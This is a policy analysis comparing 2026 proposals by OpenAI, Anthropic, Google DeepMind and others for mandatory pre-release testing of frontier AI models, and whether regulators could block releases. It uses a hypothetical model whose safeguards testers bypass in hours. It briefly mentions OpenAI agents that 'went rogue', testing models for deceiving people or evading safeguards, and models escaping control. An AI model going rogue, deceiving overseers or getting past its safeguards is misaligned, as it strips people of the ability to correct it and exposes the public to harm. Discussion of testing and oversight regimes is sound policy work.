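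A future administration could therefore weaken the duty just by understaffing CAISI, without asking Congress to repeal it. The developers would also gain little from lobbying for a bigger CAISI once the law was in force, because a shortage of testers would not delay their products.

Khan proposed either matching CAISI's funding to the number of evaluations or replacing automatic release with a limited extension. In the invented case, an extra 30 days would let CAISI test two of the three waiting models, and the third might still be released untested. The developers would lose a month of sales through no fault of their own. That seems justified for a model that might be able to attack water plants but harder to justify for a routine upgrade. Congress could reserve the extension for models that did alarmingly well in their developers' own tests for dangerous abilities.

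Some of the damage from a missed deadline can be undone, except with open-weight models. CAISI could finish testing after the launch, as it did with ChatGPT Agent in 2025, and a developer that runs the model on its own servers could then add a filter or withdraw the model. But the blueprint does not require CAISI to continue testing.

Khan also warned against displacing state laws before a federal evaluator is ready. Congress can displace those laws in a day, but building an evaluator takes years. In the meantime, laws such as California's SB 53, which is already in force, could disappear with no working federal test to replace them. OpenAI wrote that preemption should come with the federal framework "in place". It is unclear whether that means once Congress has passed the law or once CAISI can evaluate every model the law covers. The gap Khan described would open only under the first reading.

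### What disclosure could still achieve

Even without a veto, a published finding would put pressure on Alder. A bank choosing between Heron and a rival model could see that testers had got past Heron's safeguards in four hours. The water companies could check their control systems. If Alder ignored CAISI's recommendation, its executives would have to give their reasons in a document that a court might read after an attack, and some would probably fix the fault to avoid writing it.

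Congress and the states would also learn from publication what federal officials know. If the government intervened over an alarming result anyway, as thezvi expected, publication would at least let outsiders judge whether that was reasonable.

Disclosure's main limit is that the people most at risk may not be Alder's customers. A town whose water plant is attacked using Heron never chose the model and can't protect itself by buying another. Khan similarly noted that publishing a warning about a possible catastrophe does not stop the release, and a lawsuit afterward does not undo the harm.

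Developers would also write the disclosures and decide what to redact. Khan recommended that the law specify what a report must contain, require a confidential full copy for a regulator, and name someone to settle disputes over redactions. If CAISI missed the deadline, there would be no findings to publish, but Congress could at least require the developer to announce that the government had not finished its test.

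The blueprint may have more force than its ban on vetoes suggests. OpenAI also wanted companies to "implement appropriate safeguards" and face "enforceable consequences" for breaking their safety obligations. An agency or court might decide that Alder broke its duty to implement appropriate safeguards when it launched Heron with a filter CAISI had called inadequate. The blueprint leaves open whether ignoring a recommendation would count as a breach, so a statute would have to settle it. The prospect of a large enough fine after launch could affect Alder's decision much as a veto would, though thezvi doubted that fines of even a billion dollars would be enough on their own.

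### OpenAI's statements from June to October 2026

Altman lobbied in Washington the week OpenAI published the blueprint. According to Reuters, he planned to argue against required government approval and ask for more money for the Commerce Department's testing. The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* described the visit as resistance to turning a voluntary review into a "mandatory licence". Altman did oppose a license, but OpenAI had just proposed making the review itself mandatory.

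On July 15, Lehane put more emphasis on procedure. He wrote that companies had learned from recent federal tests that they needed "a consistent and repeatable approach". He listed audits, incident reports and security standards among the requirements for companies, and wrote separately that the federal government should lead testing. He did not explicitly repeat the demand for compulsory evaluation, though he referred readers to the blueprint. He also wanted CAISI to help prevent harm instead of relying mainly on "accountability afterward". That is somewhat at odds with a plan that relies mainly on accountability afterward to restrain a developer that rejects CAISI's advice.

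Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026) reported on July 29 that Altman now backed legislation to slow AI development, and that OpenAI had "changed tack" after two of its agents went rogue. In early September, Altman told Axios that the federal review of Astra was voluntary, "but we of course did it" (*Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026). He expected close work with the American and British institutes to become more important as models improved.

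The most urgent request came on September 9, when Lehane (2026) asked for "mandatory, capability-based" national rules in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* and wrote that "Congress should act before it adjourns". OpenAI contacted a number of congressional offices the same day, according to a Punchbowl News report that IAPP cited. Lehane did not name CAISI or repeat that it should have no veto, but he again presented the blueprint as the path to a federal law, so the omission probably does not mean OpenAI had changed its mind.

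Lehane went further than the blueprint in one respect. He wanted governments to agree on "shared safety bars for when and how development should slow or stop". A binding rule of that kind could stop a company during training, well before it had a product to release. He did not say who would enforce such a rule.

The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* objected that large developers already did everything on OpenAI's list, so the rules would mainly burden smaller competitors. The article slightly overstated the list by including a compulsory alignment test, which Lehane had described as OpenAI's own internal practice. He had also proposed limiting the rules to a handful of well-funded laboratories. That would protect most start-ups, but a start-up about to join that group would face the full cost of compliance just as it began to compete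 with OpenAI.

OpenAI then backed parts of a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported on September 15 that Lehane supported the bill's audit requirement, and called this OpenAI's first support for a federal mandate of third-party assessment. The blueprint had already proposed yearly audits, but OpenAI was now supporting them in a bill before Congress. The Office of Jay Obernolte (2026) listed the bill's requirements as model cards, risk-management frameworks, audits, incident reports and ongoing assessments. That list does not include a CAISI evaluation before release, which is the central duty in OpenAI's plan.

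Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, reported that OpenAI was the most supportive of negotiations in the Senate Commerce Committee, while other supporters of regulation, including Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups, feared the talks would let the industry police itself. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, reported that Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, thought an AI bill "would be impossible" before the November elections and probably in the weeks after them.

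Meanwhile, OpenAI continued with voluntary measures. Altman wrote on September 14 that the company would not wait for legislation and was now preparing written safety cases before training runs that it expected to "significantly increase capability" (Constantin 2026, in *Sam Altman*). At the end of the month, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and other executives signed an agreement on voluntary standards at the White House (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, in *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the 'bad things'*). Congress had yet to pass a law on AI when that article appeared on October 5.

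Altman told Politico in early October that the world should accept some harm from AI in return for its benefits, but not "catastrophic risks". He was willing to accept "risks that we understand". The deadline in OpenAI's blueprint is hard to reconcile with this position, because it would let a developer release a model before the government had time to examine its risks.

### What changed from 2025, and why

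In March 2025 OpenAI offered voluntary testing in return for relief from state laws. Two months later, Altman told senators that the United States needed "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", according to Fortune (2025). By June 2026 OpenAI wanted the law to require testing.

| | March 2025 | June 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers submit models? | no | yes, the most capable ones, once CAISI is ready | "mandatory" national rules, with common testing requirements |
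| Can the testers stop a release? | not addressed | no | not addressed, but governments should set standards for slowing or stopping development |
| State laws on frontier safety | exemption for companies that take part | preemption for everyone once a federal framework is in place | states should keep acting until Congress does |
| Liability | protection for companies that take part | no blanket protection | not addressed |

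OpenAI's explanation is that the models became more capable. The blueprint mentions early signs of recursive self-improvement, and Lehane wrote in September that OpenAI was supporting some California bills it had not endorsed before because of a "recent jump in capabilities". The rogue agents may help explain the stronger language from late July, but probably not the blueprint, which came out almost two months before Semafor reported the change.

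The other explanation is that OpenAI wanted one predictable federal process. By June 2026 California had a frontier safety law, other states were following, and the White House had considered a review of up to 90 days. Under a statute with a deadline, OpenAI would know how long it had to wait. The company had even more reason to want this after officials limited the release of GPT-5.6 later that month. Altman said in July that government testing was good if the process was "understandable, fair and quick", Fortune reported.

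Both explanations are probably right, but they account for different parts of the request. Concern about dangerous models explains why OpenAI asked for compulsory tests and later for standards on when to stop development. The provision that lets a company release a model because the testers were too busy makes sense mainly as protection for a launch date. But a company that cared only about predictability would have had little reason to support four more California bills in September, since they would add to the state rules it wanted Congress to replace.

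## Required testing with a power to block: Anthropic's 2026 proposal

On June 10, 2026, Anthropic asked governments to adopt its Advanced AI Framework, which proposes that the law include a way to "block or deter" the release of models that could cause a catastrophe. OpenAI, which had published its blueprint eight days earlier, did not want CAISI to have that power. Anthropic's accompanying announcement, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, acknowledged that the proposal went beyond current law and every bill then in Congress. Dario Amodei published a long essay under the same title that day.

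### Private evaluators first

The framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

Each of them would test its own models for the four risks on Anthropic's list (biological weapons, cyberattack, loss of control and automated AI research) and publish a summary of the results. Every year it would certify to a government agency that it had followed its own safety framework. It would also publish a system card, which describes a model's abilities and safeguards, whenever it launched a materially more capable model or a comparable one with materially weaker safeguards. The second condition covers a case that OpenAI's blueprint left open, in which a developer makes a product riskier without changing the model.

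Within six months of the law's enactment, developers would also have to engage an independent evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would get the developer's most capable models, its unredacted risk report and answers to reasonable questions. It would then publish a review stating whether it agreed with the developer about the risk.

These first evaluators would be private. Anthropic wrote that a government agency would "ideally" do the work and could eventually supplement or even replace the private evaluators, but its proposal would require testing before such an agency was ready. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would be built first, and the testing requirement would start once it was ready. Anthropic's version would therefore be harder for Congress to undermine by withholding money. However, six months is a short time to find qualified evaluators, and Anthropic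 wrote that a mature field of them did not yet exist.

Private evaluation also creates a risk of what Anthropic called "evaluator shopping", in which a developer picks the least demanding evaluator. Anthropic suggested several possible safeguards. The agency could rate evaluators on the rigor of their reasoning and assign highly rated ones at random when the stakes were high, and a common industry fund could pay the evaluators. Without these safeguards, the conflict of interest would be serious, because an evaluator's findings could lead to its own client's product being blocked.

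The framework does not require the evaluator to finish before a launch. Developers would engage an evaluator "regularly", and the evaluator would review the latest risk report, which might come out only every six months. OpenAI's plan is stricter about timing on paper, since it puts CAISI's evaluation before public release.

### What the agency could act on

Under the main enforcement option, an agency would read the system cards, risk reports and independent reviews, and look for any of four violations:

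- the developer had not completed and published the required documents or evaluations;
- the evaluator was not disinterested or qualified enough;
- the evaluator had too little time or access to do the job properly;
- the developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with the safeguards in place.

The third violation would change the bargaining over access that has been part of every voluntary arrangement since 2023. A developer that gave testers only two days, or a faulty version of its model, would break the law.

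The agency could seek fines for releasing a model with inadequately controlled risks, and a ban on releasing further covered models until the developer had corrected the violation. In extreme cases, it could seek limits on the use of models already on the market.

Anthropic also suggested ways to restrain the agency. Officials might have to sue for any remedy instead of imposing it themselves. They could act only on one of the four violations, not on their own assessment of a model's risk. They would have to hold models of equal ability to the same standard, and a developer could challenge a remedy in a fast-track court review. If a catastrophe seemed imminent, officials might impose a temporary measure, which would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it.

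### From an adverse evaluation to a court order

In a hypothetical case where Congress has enacted all of this, Alder's own tests rate Heron's risk as low, and Alder launches it on March 1. On March 20 the independent evaluator publishes its review, reporting the attack code and the four-hour bypass and concluding that Heron, as sold, poses a significant risk of catastrophic harm.

That is the fourth violation, so the agency needs no tests of its own. Alder is developing a stronger filter and asks for three weeks, but the agency decides that an attack could come sooner. On March 23 it sues Alder and temporarily bars Heron from working on industrial control software. The ban will lapse on April 22 unless a judge upholds it.

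Alder argues in court that the evaluator exaggerated, because other tools can write similar code. A statute would have to settle whether a judge could reopen that question or only confirm what the evaluator had found, since the framework does not. Alder also points to a rival's equally capable model, which is still on sale without restrictions. In response, the agency has to either show that the rival's safeguards are stronger or take action against the rival too.

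On April 15 the judge upholds the restriction and orders Alder to hold back its next covered model until an evaluator confirms that the new filter works. An evaluator confirms this in May, and the order ends. Customers can use Heron for everything else throughout.

If CAISI instead discovers the bypass and the independent evaluator misses it, the agency can't sue. It might argue that the evaluator had too little time or access, but if the evaluator had plenty of both and made a mistake, officials would know about the attack code and have no remedy under this law. Keeping officials' judgment out of the process protects developers from arbitrary decisions, but it wastes some of the secret knowledge that is the best reason for government testing.

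### A range of options and an aviation analogy

Anthropic recommended the transparency and evaluation duties outright. It listed the blocking power under "possible approaches". Legislators could mix and match the remedies and safeguards in these approaches, or begin with a "lighter-touch model" and revisit the choice as AI advanced. A law with only large fines would also fit the phrase "block or deter". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described Amodei as wanting an agency that could block a release "immediately, from Day 1", which is firmer than anything in the framework.

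In his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared AI to cars, airplanes and drugs, which modern economies depend on but which can kill many people if designed or operated badly. He wanted regulation modeled on agencies like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with a model's release "blocked or reversed" if it did not meet high safety standards. Either a government agency or private organizations that the government authorized and inspected could do the testing.

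The aviation analogy suggests a stricter system than the framework sets out. An aircraft manufacturer has to prove that a new type of airplane is safe and get the FAA's approval before the airplane can carry passengers. Under the framework, Alder could launch Heron without approval, and the agency would have to prove a violation afterward. This is closer to American car regulation, in which manufacturers certify their own cars and the government can order a recall.

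Amodei wrote that the most powerful systems might come to resemble nuclear materials more than airplanes, "perhaps relatively soon", and might then need more aggressive rules.

### What Anthropic had asked for before

Anthropic was much more cautious about legislation in 2024. It concluded that the benefits of California's SB 1047 probably outweighed its drawbacks, but Amodei now writes that he had "mixed feelings" about the bill. Nobody yet knew how the dangers would appear or how to test for them, so a law might have created pointless work and missed the real risks. He had seen this happen with Anthropic's voluntary safety policy. A company that fixes its requirements in advance, he wrote, may well put 95% of its compliance effort into ones that turn out to matter very little. A legislature also cannot revise a statute as easily as a company can revise its own policy.

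The company therefore asked for disclosure in 2025. That June, Amodei urged Congress to write transparency rules instead of freezing state AI regulation for ten years, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. Anthropic then backed California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety practices. It argued that without such a law, developers could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programs as their models became more powerful. It later supported similar laws in New York and Illinois.

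Amodei said Anthropic asked for more in 2026 because the risks had arrived, and his main example was the hacking ability of Mythos Preview. This fits what Anthropic told the White House in March 2025, when it wanted compulsory testing if evidence showed that AI posed serious national-security risks. Anthropic itself judged that its own product met this condition, and the change is convenient for a company that sells itself as the safety-minded developer. But CAISI and UK AISI have since measured similar abilities in other companies' models, so the evidence does not depend on Anthropic's own claims.

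### The draft bill of October 2026

By October Anthropic had turned the framework into a draft bill and shown it to members of Congress. The draft would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), a Bloomberg story based on Politico's reporting. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an AI system that had gone beyond human control.

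*Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* (Tom's Hardware) adds that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and that developers could pay them as long as the payment did not affect their independence. The framework had left the choice of department open. The draft apparently keeps the framework's payment arrangement, which makes evaluator shopping a concern.

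An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represented the framework's proposals. If the reports are accurate, the bill is narrower than the framework in two ways. Automated research is no longer a reason to block a model, which makes some sense because the framework included it only as something that could speed up the other three dangers. The second change, adding the word "imminently", matters more. A court might find that Heron poses a significant risk but not an imminent one, because nobody knows of an attacker who plans to use it. The framework required an imminent risk only for temporary emergency measures, so the reports may describe only the bill's emergency power.

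Anthropic has also objected to one version of a blocking power. Disagreements with the company held up a bill that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were close to proposing, according to a Punchbowl report summarized in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*. Anthropic wanted public disclosure of risks and opposed giving the Commerce Department an "ongoing injunction power". The framework's safeguards were meant to prevent an open-ended power, and Commerce is the department that restricted two of Anthropic's models in June. The bill was still in the works in September, when sources told Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*) that it was the only AI safety bill with a chance of passing before 2027.

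### Rules for a handful of rivals

The thresholds would apply to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and potentially Meta, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of using strict rules to lock in its dominance. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, had already accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" in October 2025, according to Tom's Hardware.

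The thresholds weaken this accusation because they exempt almost every start-up and apply to Anthropic. They don't fully answer it, because a challenger that crossed them would take on the cost of compliance while still trying to catch up.

A better objection is that the thresholds measure size, and a small developer can build a dangerous model. The framework would cover Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, only if the company met both the computing and the financial thresholds. Anthropic partly accepted this objection. It expected that, over time, developers might need less computing power to train dangerous models, and suggested that a threshold based on a model's abilities might then make sense. It also wanted the agency to review the criteria at least once a year.

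Sacks also argued, in Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*, that an "FDA for AI" could lose the US the race with China, because the American lead was only six to nine months and "every month counts". This is a strong argument against making every model wait for approval. It is weaker against the framework, which would let most launches go ahead and delay only developers with a violation.

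### Models that a company uses only internally

A power to block public releases would not apply to a model that a developer keeps for its own use, even if the model got out of the developer's control or someone stole it.

The framework deals with internal use mainly through disclosure. Risk reports would have to cover any internal model substantially riskier than the ones on sale, and the evaluator would have access to the developer's most capable models. Officials would therefore probably learn of a dangerous internal model, though perhaps not for several months.

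It is less clear whether the government could block a developer's internal use of a model. Anthropic's proposed remedies apply to "deployment". The framework elsewhere mentions "internal model deployments", so a court could read a ban as covering a company's own use, but Amodei's essay refers to blocking a "release". Legislators who wanted to cover internal models would have to write that into the law. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) would do so by requiring models to pass safety tests even if only the developer's staff would use them. That would close the gap but create a considerable burden, since developers try out unfinished versions all the time and somebody would have to decide which ones needed a test.

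### The risk of political abuse

OpenAI's worry about a politically motivated veto also applies to the agency in Anthropic's proposal. Thomas noted that presidents can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so legislators can no longer solve this problem by choosing a nominally independent agency.

Anthropic had reason to worry that officials might abuse the power to block, because it was already in court with the Pentagon, which had blacklisted it as a supply-chain risk. The proposal's safeguards would make abuse harder, since an administration that wanted to punish Alder would need an adverse evaluation or a procedural fault and would then have to persuade a judge. But officials would still decide whether an evaluator was "sufficiently" qualified or had "sufficient" access, and they could apply those words more strictly to one company than to another. Even if Alder won in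 court, it might lose months of sales first.

The best reply is that officials can already block models without such a law, as they did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two days after Anthropic published the framework. LawAI called this a "de facto licensing regime" and concluded that federal legislation was urgent. A developer would probably be safer under a statute that lists violations and provides a right to a hearing. But that holds only if the statute replaces the improvised methods, and the framework's enforcement provisions would leave export-control powers unchanged. An administration that lost its case against Alder could still send a letter like the one Anthropic received.

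Anthropic also addressed OpenAI's concern that government approval would shield developers from responsibility. It wanted the law to specify that compliance would not by itself give a company immunity or even a presumption against liability. If someone used Heron to attack a water plant, Alder could tell the court that it had followed every rule, but the court could still hold it liable.

### Hassabis's plan for a required pass

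On July 14 Demis Hassabis proposed a system that would at first be less strict than Anthropic's but could become stricter. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* called for an industry-funded standards body under federal supervision, with independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers on its board. The body would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories to test models for cyber, biological and other serious dangers, and for signs that they were deceiving people or trying to get around their safeguards.

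Under Hassabis's plan, developers would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", any frontier model, including foreign and open-weight ones, would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. Alder would then have to show that Heron was safe enough before selling it, much as an aircraft manufacturer does, so the plan fits Amodei's analogy better than Anthropic's own framework does. Hassabis also thought the testing body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if necessary.

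This goes well beyond Google's white paper from the month before, in which auditors would begin by checking only whether developers had followed their own procedures. But Hassabis did not explain who would decide when the tests were good enough to become compulsory. If the developers that paid for the body had a lot of influence over that decision, the voluntary stage might last a long time. He told Axios that he wanted the body running before the end of the year.

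Claims Journal (2026) reported that Sam Altman, Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella and xAI founder Elon Musk all praised the plan. Jack Clark of Anthropic called it "excellent". Their praise is weak evidence that they would accept the compulsory stage, because the first stage would add little to what they were already giving CAISI.

Thomas, who had proposed a similar body in April, found enforcement the least developed part of such plans, which did not specify who would check compliance or what would happen when a developer disputed a result. He suggested that disputes go first to the body's board, then to a supervising agency and finally to a federal court. He also wanted independent members to outnumber industry members on the board.

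### Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Microsoft's *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023) endorsed a stronger plan than any of these proposals, in which Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley called for a licensing regime under an independent oversight body. In July 2026 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was less specific. He complained of "regulation without transparent or complete rules", according to The Next Web's *Microsoft's Brad Smith* (2026). He told Fortune (2026) that the government lacked the tools it needed and should avoid being heavy-handed but "have enough of a touch" to do its job. Smith clearly wanted published rules, but those remarks do not show whether Microsoft still wanted licenses or would accept a power to block.

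Meta preferred to supervise itself. In an August essay, Mark Zuckerberg promised that Meta's independent board would approve its safety criteria for releases and review whether each release met them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). A board that can block a release could stop a dangerous model sooner than a court could. But the promise covers only Meta, and the company could presumably withdraw it.

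Zuckerberg also raised concerns about a proposed national AI regulator in a call with Trump that month, according to a Politico report cited in The Next Web's *Every binding AI review Washington has proposed has come back voluntary*. The White House's remaining options were an industry-funded body of the kind Hassabis wanted and a voluntary rating scheme like the film industry's. The article does not show that the call changed anyone's mind.

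Musk had supported SB 1047 in August 2024, calling it a "tough call" but citing AI's "risk to the public" (Fortune, 2024). Nine days after Hassabis published his plan, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that Musk wanted competitors to examine one another's models before release, with government intervention only as a last resort. Rivals have the expertise and a strong incentive to find faults, but they also have an incentive to exaggerate them, because delaying one company's release helps the others. Few developers would want a competitor studying an unreleased product.

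### Who would decide on release

After Hassabis published his plan, Clark wrote that "everyone at the frontier of AI agrees that third parties should test" AI systems. The three leading developers did broadly agree on this, but not on whether a bad result should stop a release.

| Proposal | Who tests | Must developers take part? | Who decides on release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 2026 | CAISI | yes, for the most capable models, once CAISI is ready; a developer may release without an evaluation if CAISI misses its deadline | the developer |
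| Anthropic, June 2026 | the developer, then a private evaluator; possibly a government agency later | yes, with an independent evaluator within six months of enactment | the developer, unless an agency establishes a violation and obtains a ban or restriction, possibly only through a court |
| Google DeepMind (Hassabis), July 2026 | an industry-funded standards body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | no at first; yes once the tests have proved reliable | the developer at first; later, a model must pass before release in the United States |
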